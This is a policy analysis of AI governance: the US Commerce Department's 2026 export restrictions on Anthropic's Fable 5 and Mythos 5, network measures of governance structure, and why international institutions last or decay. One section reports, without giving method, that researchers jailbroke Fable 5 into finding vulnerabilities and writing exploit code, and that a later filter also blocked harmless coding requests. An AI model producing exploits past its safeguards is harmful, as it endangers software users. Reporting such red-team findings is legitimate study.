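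BIS rescinded the diffusion rule, which also deleted the control list's entry for model weights. Five months earlier, Commerce had restricted two models without using that entry.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration was already considering whether to vet such models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the executive order would have made vetting mandatory, and a draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days of access.

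The order he signed on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

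Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power to require export licences. The order therefore created no licensing scheme but did not rule out a licence requirement under export law.

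Agencies had 60 days to design the review. They finalised it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House still had not published it.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

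Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any destination abroad or to "any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. This included its own foreign employees in the United States.

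Lutnick cited as legal grounds a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, he wrote that officials feared such services could use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

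Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, then tested whether other models could reproduce the exploit that Amazon researchers had got from Fable. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could do so, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Commerce has not published any evidence against it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that administration officials gave a different reason for acting, which was that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

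On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

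By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The licence requirement ended, but the commitments it produced extend to models Anthropic had not yet built.

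### Is using a model abroad an export?

It is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Canada sends Fable a question, because the model stays on a server and only an answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power today. The legal analysis in Mondaq describes Commerce's position on remote access as novel, along with its treatment of a model as a controlled item.

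The rule on deemed exports has a similar problem, because it requires a "release" of technology and a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the finished program a computer runs, and the regulations still do not treat sharing that program as a deemed export.

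The letter's scope is hard to defend too. The military-intelligence regulation covers specific countries, yet Lutnick used it to restrict foreign nationals of every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on that question. The November rule mostly avoids the question by attaching the licence requirement to chips, which are clearly exportable goods.

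### Where export rules meet safety rules

Export rules and safety rules overlap most on cyberattacks. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require developers to assess whether a model could help with a serious attack. Company safety frameworks also set out protections against theft of a model's weights, which help keep the model away from foreign militaries. Anthropic had done much of this work for Fable. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic before the launch and together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, but Commerce still sent its letter three days after the release.

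Complying with safety laws does not protect a developer from an export order. Developers can look up the thresholds in SB 53, but Commerce has not published the level of risk at which it would restrict a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for rating *jailbreaks*, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks would be rated on what they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use in a real attack and how easily others could discover them. Commerce could use the scale to decide when to act, but it is not required to.

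An export order is also faster and stronger than the state safety laws, which do not ban dangerous models as such. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, but it gained that power only in August 2026.

As a safety measure, though, the June letter was poorly targeted. It left American citizens free to use Fable, although they could misuse it just as foreigners could. Anthropic suspended access worldwide only because it could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider controls for checking users' nationality. If companies install them, a future order could cut off everyone except Americans.

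The most serious conflict is over outside testing. As worded, the June letter also covered the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and officials of the EU's AI Office. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. If the Commission did this while a similar export order was in force, Anthropic would need an American licence to comply with European law. This conflict did not arise in June because the Commission could not yet enforce that part of the Act.

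Kessler has tied export controls to the voluntary review. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to cooperate, Kessler said BIS has "tools at our disposal" against models whose developers stay outside the review, according to S&P Global. At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

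### Security against cooperation

The security case for export controls is that a licence requirement can keep a product from a rival military, which voluntary commitments do not bind. This is most convincing for chips, because they are physical goods that few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Some chips still get past the controls. Johnson describes scrutiny of the Chinese company Megaspeed, which reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Enforcement also depends on how much effort BIS puts in. According to S&P Global, by July 2026 BIS had added no one to its Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008.

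The case for export rules on models depends on whether foreign rivals already have the same capability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and a government has good reason to keep that ability from hostile intelligence services. But if Kimi K2.7 could do everything in the Amazon report, as Anthropic found, then blocking Fable did not deprive China of that ability. Commerce may have worried that the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities, but it has not made that argument in public.

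Critics who think export controls undermine cooperation can point to their effects on US allies. Allies lost models they were using for cyber defence, Axios reports, and had no say in the decision. The November rule requires licences for Thailand, a treaty ally, and Holland & Knight expects it to disrupt Israeli chip designers immediately. Because these rules are not based on a shared text, other governments cannot sign them, propose amendments or hold the United States to them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that even American companies increasingly face private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

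Washington has also used export rules as a bargaining tool in trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on its lists. Within weeks the administration agreed to suspend the change as part of a trade deal with China, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains. Other governments have less reason to treat a restriction as a matter of principle if the United States will suspend it in exchange for trade concessions.

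American pressure does sometimes lead other countries to tighten their own rules. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands, home to leading makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, began requiring licences to export some of it, and BIS then extended its equipment controls, apparently to match theirs. Malaysia announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips. China has responded with its own controls. Since August 2023 it has required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover goods made abroad. Uses in advanced chips and military AI would be reviewed case by case. Beijing suspended the rule for a year under the same trade truce.

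## How is the structure of AI governance measured, and what do the measurements show?

Researchers can describe AI governance as a network in which each point is an instrument or institution and each line is a connection, such as one text citing another or two bodies sharing member governments. The pattern of lines matters because losing one point can affect two networks of the same size very differently. So far, researchers have mostly counted and compared the instruments and institutions, and they know much less about the connections between them.

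### Density and centralisation

*Density* is the share of all possible links that exist. In a network of n instruments there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so with E links:

density = 2E / (n(n − 1))

*Centralisation* is the degree to which the links run through one or a few members. The sociologist Linton Freeman published the usual measure in the late 1970s. It starts from each member's *degree*, which is the number of links it has. Subtract every member's degree from the highest degree in the network, add up the gaps, and divide by the largest total that a network of that size could have:

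centralisation = (sum of gaps to the highest degree) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

A network scores 0 if all its members have the same number of links, and 1 if it is a star, in which one hub links to every other member and those members have no links to each other.

Six instruments with six links can form very different networks:

| | Hub with five spokes, two of which also link to each other | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
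| Density | 12/30 = 0.40 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| Degrees | 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Sum of gaps | 0 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18 | 0 |
| Centralisation | 18/20 = 0.90 | 0 |
| Largest connected group after the loss of the member with most links | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Suppose the hub is a set of principles that five national laws cite. If the organisation behind the principles withdraws them, three of the laws lose their only link, and the other two stay connected because one cites the other. In a ring of six laws, where each cites the next, removing any one leaves the other five connected in a chain. Both networks have a density of 0.40, so density alone is a poor guide to whether a network stays connected when a document is withdrawn.

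Centralisation is a weakness mainly when the hub is also the member most likely to leave. If one of the six members drops out at random, there is a five-in-six chance that it is a spoke, in which case the rest stay connected through the hub. If two drop out at random, the largest connected group averages 3.2 of the four remaining members in both the hub network and the ring.

Both formulas treat every link as mutual and equally strong, which legal links rarely are. For example, a Texas law protects companies that follow NIST's guidance, so the dependence runs only from Texas to NIST. Researchers can allow for this by counting incoming and outgoing links separately. They also need to know what would happen if a link broke. New York copied much of its frontier AI law from California, but its law would stay in force if California repealed SB 53. If NIST withdrew its guidance, however, companies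 in Texas would have to find another recognised framework to keep their defence.

### Counting institutions

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) set out a research agenda that separated mapping AI governance from judging it, and proposed mapping its scale, diversity and density. Geith's later conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, added hierarchy to these measures and described a new dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024.

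Scale is the number of institutions, and diversity is how much they differ, for example in whether governments or companies run them. Hierarchy is whether some have authority over others. Density is harder to define because political scientists often use the word for overlap in institutions' members or subjects. Two bodies can overlap completely in this sense even if neither cites the other, so a "dense" regime complex may not have a high density by the formula above.

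That agenda led to *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), Guey, Bougault and colleagues call it the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. According to their summary, it describes institutions that have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only weakly in function.

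Weak differentiation means that many institutions do much the same work instead of dividing it up. This can waste effort, but it can also help when an institution closes, because another may already be doing the same job. Whether the other institution could take over depends on its funding, staff and members, which a count of functions doesn't measure.

Lewin Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance* (2022) sorted the main actors by who drives them and by whether they work within existing institutions. It found that the field was fragmented but centred on the OECD. The G20, for example, based its own AI principles on the OECD's, although no government has to obey the OECD on AI. The later finding of no hierarchy is compatible with this, because it measures authority rather than influence.

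The 2025 study covers about a hundred institutions, all of them international, so it cannot show how the AI Act relates to a technical standard or how a company framework relates to a state law. It also ends before the newest bodies appeared. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) extends the work by comparing AI with other cross-border policy issues.

### Counting laws and requirements

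Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of changes in digital policy, tracks national rules in more detail, with entries for individual proposals, consultations and decrees. According to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026), it monitors the G20 countries daily, links each entry to an official government source and lets anyone download the data.

For some questions, it is better to measure the individual requirements in laws than the laws themselves. Counting laws would miss the differences among the three American states on audits and reporting deadlines, which comparing requirements can show. But similarity alone does not establish a connection between two requirements, because two legislatures may have copied the same source or arrived at the same idea separately.

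Any such comparison also goes out of date quickly. Buza and Yönt Gökcen's highlights for September 2026 alone include a call by 20 governments and the EU for control of frontier models, and a statement on AI by the G20's innovation ministers. In the same month, Italy issued a decree on liability under the AI Act, and China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

Researchers' findings also depend on which documents they collect. MIT's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) uses a language model to classify documents by the AI risks they address. Most of the documents come from the United States, and the project describes its patterns as indicative while it finishes validating the method. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents from international and European bodies, including eight from EU bodies.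 The team coded six documents by hand, used software to find recurring topics in all 13, and identified 157 concepts in ten themes.

Themes that look dominant may reflect American concerns in the first collection and European concerns in the second. The finding that AI institutions cluster in Europe is open to the same doubt. Europe hosts many international organisations, but they are also easy to find because they publish a great deal in English.

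### Membership and purpose

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. To find out where it would fit among existing bodies, Guey and colleagues chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions and scored each from public documents. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

One score, for breadth of membership, runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Another, for formalisation, gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The team also rated the emphasis that each text places on seven families of principles, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them into an index:

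orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that a text stresses sovereignty and development more than rights and safety. These are eight of the fifteen results:

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
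| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All eight Western-led cases have negative scores, and none is open to every state. Guey and colleagues classify only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative as combining open membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. They conclude that a second pole of AI governance is forming, and that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to anchor it.

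The seven cases that are not Western-led also have little formal structure, averaging 1.9 out of 5 for formalisation, compared with 3.4 for the eight Western-led cases. The two groups differ even more clearly in their priorities. Closing the global gap in AI capacity is a central goal in six of those seven cases but in none of the Western-led ones.

However, the index is skewed towards positive scores, because three families of principles raise a score and only two lower it. Scores can range from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasised all five families would score +1. UNESCO's text scores +1, so it may lean towards sovereignty and development, or it may emphasise all five families fully.

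This matters for the main finding because UNESCO is also open to all states, and it falls outside the supposedly near-empty corner only if the boundary runs between +1.0 and +1.5. If a second reader rated UNESCO's emphasis on rights half a point lower, its orientation score would match that of China's 2023 initiative. The team has published its data so that others can check such judgements, but it has not tested whether independent readers would agree on the scores.

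The choice of cases raises a similar problem. The fifteen cases do not include the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with near-universal membership that works on closing the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that it is a technical agency, not a general rule-maker for AI, and would score near the middle. That is plausible, but scoring it would have been more convincing.

WAICO is hard to compare with the rest because the team scored its founding announcement against laws and treaties that governments had negotiated line by line. Announcements tend to promise something to everyone. The scores describe the organisation as China proposed it, and its current status is covered later.

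Guey and colleagues measured only similarity, so closeness on this chart does not mean connection, even though the word "pole" suggests a group whose members are linked. For example, WAICO and the BRICS statement have the same orientation score, but that does not show that either builds on the other. Guey and colleagues also predict that few countries will belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around shared democratic values. Checking this prediction would test for links and would require only membership lists.

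### Anchors and hooks

*Decoding AI Governance* directly examines how governance instruments connect, which the counts of institutions do not. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published it with Microsoft as a first draft for comment. The draft offers three tools.

The *stack* sorts instruments from most abstract to most technical, with international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and industry standards at the bottom. The *map* adds a second axis for subjects such as transparency and safety, so a reader can see, for example, that a subject has many laws but few technical standards.

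The third tool traces the links between instruments. An *anchor* is an instrument that others build on, and a *hook* is an instrument that builds on an anchor. The same text can be both. For example, the reporting questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima process is an anchor for instruments on identifying and managing risks, but it is a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

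In network terms, an anchor has many incoming links and a hook has at least one outgoing link. A researcher could rank instruments by counting these links. The draft does not do this, and it allows different users to choose different anchors. A standards engineer might start from ISO/IEC 42001 and work up, while a diplomat might start from the OECD principles and work down. This flexibility is useful for someone planning a new rule, but it means two people can correctly draw different networks from the same instruments.

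Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, report that the stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025. Each layer is a kind of instrument, so the count depends partly on how fine the draft's categories are. Still, the increase suggests that AI governance has become more varied as well as larger.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise an April 2026 discussion of the tools among unnamed officials, researchers and other specialists. Some participants warned of "anchor inflation", in which people call so many instruments foundational that the label no longer helps to organise the rest. They thought that the OECD's AI principles and its definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor.

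Simple arithmetic supports the warning. If twelve laws all build on one text, every pair has a common starting point, which makes the laws easier to compare, but repealing that text would affect all twelve. If the same laws build on six texts, two laws to each, 60 of the 66 possible pairs have no common starting point, but repealing one text would affect only two laws.

The draft's central claim is that AI governance can stay coherent if its instruments connect well, even if they never become alike. Nobody has tested this. A test would have to compare coherence among well-connected instruments with coherence among poorly connected ones. One possible measure is the number of hours a company spends complying with a second country's rules after it has met the first country's.

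Participants also pointed out that an instrument or institution may not do in practice what its layer suggests. For instance, a government safety institute set up to look out for future risks might gradually shift towards enforcement, but a fixed map would still show it in its old role. They asked for a map that is kept up to date, with separate views for heavily regulated sectors such as health care and finance.

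### The words around "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used network measures in full, but their points are words. They wanted to know whether the EU, the United States and China mean the same thing by terms such as "safety". Their method has four steps:

1. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.
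2. They turned set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms.
3. They slid a window of 15 terms along the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together.
4. They scored each pair and dropped the weak links, with an exception for a few essential words such as "AI" and "safety".

The score, called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance. If p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, then:

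NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / (−ln p(x,y))

It is 0 if the terms meet only as often as chance would predict and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

| | EU | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term with the most links | "high risk" | "risk" | *anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms best connected to other well-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified bodies (accredited outside assessors) | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
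| Terms closest to "safety", with NPMI | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product that needs certification before sale, the United States as a system that should work reliably in each sector, and China as a service that must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this mismatch *structural incommensurability*. In their view, the shared vocabulary hides it, and technical adjustments cannot align rules that govern different things.

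Their published counts support the three findings very unevenly. In the EU texts, "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". Because the window moves one term at a time, each mention of a word falls in about 15 windows, so 975 windows imply at least 65 mentions of "health". In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in just 15 windows, which is what a single mention of each word would produce. The claim that American policy treats safety as an engineering property therefore seems to depend, in this measure, on one mention of each word. The Chinese link between *anquan* and "stability" has more support, with at least nine mentions.

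The scores also can't be compared across columns, so a higher American score does not mean a closer association. In the Chinese texts, every window with the term for "rights and interests" also contains *anquan*, but the pair scores only 0.225 because the formula discounts for how common *anquan* is. It would turn up near almost any word.

The most-linked terms are also closely ranked. Guo and Zhang's centrality scores are consistent with networks of 50 terms each, which would mean that "risk" links to 19 of the 49 other terms in the American network and "AI" to 18. One link more or less could change which term comes first.

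The American network is also partly out of date, because it includes Biden's revoked executive order. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that they studied official texts, not enforcement, and that their results may change over time.

Their broad description is still plausible because other evidence supports it. China's chatbot rules restrict political content, and the EU regulates AI through its product safety system. But this does not necessarily rule out coordination, since rules for different objects can call for some of the same evidence, as California's law and the EU's Code of Practice do.

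### The missing map of links

None of these studies maps the links among all four of laws, standards, company frameworks and export rules, and no other published study appears to. One obstacle is deciding what counts as a link, because that choice can completely change the result.

There are 36 possible pairs among nine instruments: the AI Act, its Code of Practice, one company's safety framework, the three American state laws, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the US export regulations. A strict count includes only pairs in which one instrument requires the other or gives it legal effect. If the company has signed the Code and is large enough for the state laws to apply, five pairs qualify: the Act with the Code, and the company framework with the Code and with each state law.

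A wider count adds copying, such as New York's and Illinois's from California, and crosswalks, such as the table that matches NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001. The widest count also includes general references to outside standards, which the state laws and the Code all contain.

| What counts as a link | Links | Density | Centralisation | Most links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement or legal effect | 5 | 0.14 | 0.46 | Company framework |
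| Also copying and crosswalks | 8 | 0.22 | 0.36 | Company framework |
| Also general references to standards | 15 | 0.42 | 0.27 | California's law and ISO/IEC 42001 |

The density triples from the first count to the last, and the centre moves from a document that a company can rewrite to a statute and a published standard. If the company framework is removed, the largest connected group contains two of the eight remaining instruments in the strict network and seven of the eight in the widest. Someone could call AI governance fragile or robust on the same facts, depending on whether they count a passing reference to "international standards" as much as a legal duty. A useful map would need to record the type of each link and what happens when it breaks.

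Export rules have no links in any of the three counts, because none of the other eight instruments refers to them or borrows from them. Yet they can matter more than any other instrument on the list. For example, an order like the one against Anthropic could delay the European Commission's own testing of a model. A count of citations would not find this connection, because it comes from the order's effects and not from a reference in a text. To find such connections, researchers would have to start from events, such as the shutdown of Fable 5, and trace which rules were involved.

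Company frameworks are also hard to measure because companies can revise them at will. A researcher would need dated copies of every framework and would have to check after each revision whether the thresholds had changed.

### Shared wording and shared practice

Even a complete map of texts would not show whether organisations that use the same words do the same things. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. According to Guey and colleagues, they found that the guidelines appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant and how to apply them.

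Guo and Zhang take the same view of "safety" in laws and official policy. The specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion leaned toward the opposite view, that governments differed mostly in language and infrastructure and much less in their underlying goals. One speaker added that some apparent divergence arises because governments are moving in the same direction at different speeds.

The two views call for different remedies. Shared definitions and crosswalks should remove much of the difficulty if different words express similar goals. But if the same words express different goals, a crosswalk could make matters worse by leading a company to believe it has met a requirement that it has not. Each view is probably right in some places. American and European rules on cyberattacks seem to use different words for similar goals, while European and Chinese law may use "safety" for different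 goals.

Finding out requires comparing what developers do in practice, starting with a duty that appears in many instruments, such as testing a model before release. A researcher would ask which tests a developer ran for each regulator, what result would have stopped the release, and whether any result ever did. Much of the evidence is unavailable because Model Reports go only to the EU's AI Office and the Illinois audits do not start until 2028.

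## What makes a set of overlapping institutions last or decay?

The oldest international texts on AI date from 2019, which is too recent to show how long such arrangements last. Trade, energy, health and refugee policy have much longer records, but scholars of those fields disagree about whether overlapping institutions protect or weaken one another. Part of the disagreement is about whether the thing that has to survive is an organisation, a text or a way of behaving.

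### How often international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 (39%) of the 561 intergovernmental organisations it studied no longer existed by 2015, although scholars of international relations had long assumed that such organisations rarely cease to exist. Governments had founded all 561 between 1815 and 2005, and each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them ended within a decade.

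| How the organisation ended | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A successor replaced it | 61 | The League of Nations, replaced by the United Nations |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 | The Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| It fell into disuse, with no activity for over ten years | 48 | The Conference of Independent African States |
| It merged with another body or joined one | 40 | Two European space organisations that became the European Space Agency |
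| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | The European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |
| Unknown | 6 | |

The 39% figure overstates the loss of cooperation, because in 101 cases another organisation replaced or absorbed the old one and usually carried on some of its work. Only 110 of the 561 organisations, about a fifth, were dissolved, fell into disuse or expired.

About 19% of existing international organisations ended in the 1910s, 29% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War, but only 5% in the 1980s. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 were gone by 1929. Those 16 included only two of the nineteen technical bodies, but six of the ten economic bodies and both security bodies. The International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union survived both world wars and still exist.

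Size seems to help. Organisations that survived the First World War had 14 members on average in 1914, twice as many as those that did not. But organisations that work well may attract more members, so size could be a result of their success rather than a cause. The effect of global reach is harder to assess. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, European bodies have about seven times the risk of death of global ones, but bodies that restrict membership by geography, as regional bodies do, have a far lower risk, so the two estimates conflict for the same organisations. The raw figures, which are easier to trust, show that 41% of regional bodies had died, against 28% of global ones.

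An organisation can also survive without doing its job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations meant to promote free trade among their members, and classified each one for every year between 1948 and 2013. Gray used a standard model to predict members' trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. An organisation was alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and a *zombie* if it stayed active but trade fell short. It was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

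The trade test is crude, because members may trade too little for reasons that no secretariat can fix, and it ignores work in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, never freed up much trade, but it moved into security in 1990 and now has what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Even so, counting the organisations that exist on paper clearly overstates how many are working.

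Zombie institutions can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body, went eighteen years without a full meeting before its members gathered again in 2012. Gray argues in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), that regular meetings can be worth keeping up even when they produce little, because they preserve legal authority and working relationships for when politics change.

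### Why institutions persist

The standard explanation for why international institutions last begins with Robert Keohane's 1984 argument that they are easier to maintain than to build. Governments that abandon a body have to negotiate its replacement from scratch, and may not get one. Officials also learn how the existing body works, and each country that adopts its rules makes them more useful to the others.

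Over time, an institution gains people with a stake in it. Companies and ministries adapt their routines to its rules, and its staff look for new tasks when the old ones run out. The commissions that governed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube were two of only three European regional bodies to survive the First World War. Both had their own vessels and maintained the rivers, and the Danube commission collected dues from ships. The peace settlement changed the commissions' membership but preserved them because governments could not easily replace their services.

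If this explanation is right, an organisation's risk of death should fall with age. The risk is in fact highest in the first three decades and levels off at about fifty years. But the same pattern would appear if age made no difference and the weakest organisations died first. The First World War offers a small test, in which age did not help. The organisations that died and those that survived were almost the same age in 1914, at 22 and 23 years respectively.

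The 61 successions are a bigger problem for the theory, which predicts that governments will reform an old body before they pay for a new one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that governments may replace a body to get around members who would veto its reform.

Gray puts more weight on the staff. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act without constant approval from governments, or if they were based in cities where people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees there, from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown. The Caribbean Community is based in Georgetown, Guyana, where this supplement was 25%, and a report it commissioned described trouble filling senior posts. Yet Jakarta had the same supplement, and Gray codes the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, based there, as alive. The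 causation could also run the other way for independence, since governments may leave more power with a secretariat that already works well.

Overlapping institutions are also protected because one body can stand in for another. Alter and Meunier noted in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that governments sometimes negotiate a second agreement so that they can keep cooperating if the first one fails. This helps less if the bodies fail for the same reasons. Suppose three organisations do the same job and each has a 20% chance of closing within ten years. If the closures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three depend on one government's money, the chance could be close to 20%. Organisations closed in waves around the world wars, which suggests that closures are often far from independent.

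Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, note that competition between overlapping institutions can lead to open turf battles or settle into a stable division of labour. Dividing the work saves money but removes some of the protection that overlap provides, because a specialised body may no longer be able to do another's job.

### The case for loose arrangements

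Climate policy is the best-known case in which scholars have defended a regime complex. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Victor and Keohane (2010) describe a loosely coupled set of narrower regimes with no integrated system above them. They expected it to persist and thought attempts to build a comprehensive regime would probably fail. They also saw advantages in it, because governments can try out emissions trading in one place and forest protection in another, and can change one arrangement without reopening the rest.

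A loose arrangement can still be a bad one. Keohane and Victor set six standards that a regime complex has to meet: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (clear rules), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (sound knowledge behind its decisions). Only sustainability is directly about lasting, so a complex could persist for decades and fail the other five.

The survival of overlapping climate institutions is poor evidence of their success. *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, by Abbott, Green and Keohane, observes that a large body of intergovernmental institutions has achieved only limited cuts in emissions, mainly because governments did not want to commit more. These limited results are a weak argument for a single regime, since the same reluctant governments would have had to run it.

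### How overlap can wear rules down

When no rule outranks another, governments can often choose the one they prefer. Alter and Meunier distinguish three ways of doing this:

- *Forum shopping* aims at a favourable decision on one problem.
- *Regime shifting* moves the whole discussion elsewhere in order to change the wider rules.
- *Strategic inconsistency* means deliberately creating a contradictory rule in a second institution, which gives a government more room to choose between them.

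Developing countries used regime shifting after the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted strict rules on patents. They encouraged bodies such as the World Health Organization to take positions on how to balance patents against public health. They then cited those positions in the WTO and negotiated for exceptions to its rules.

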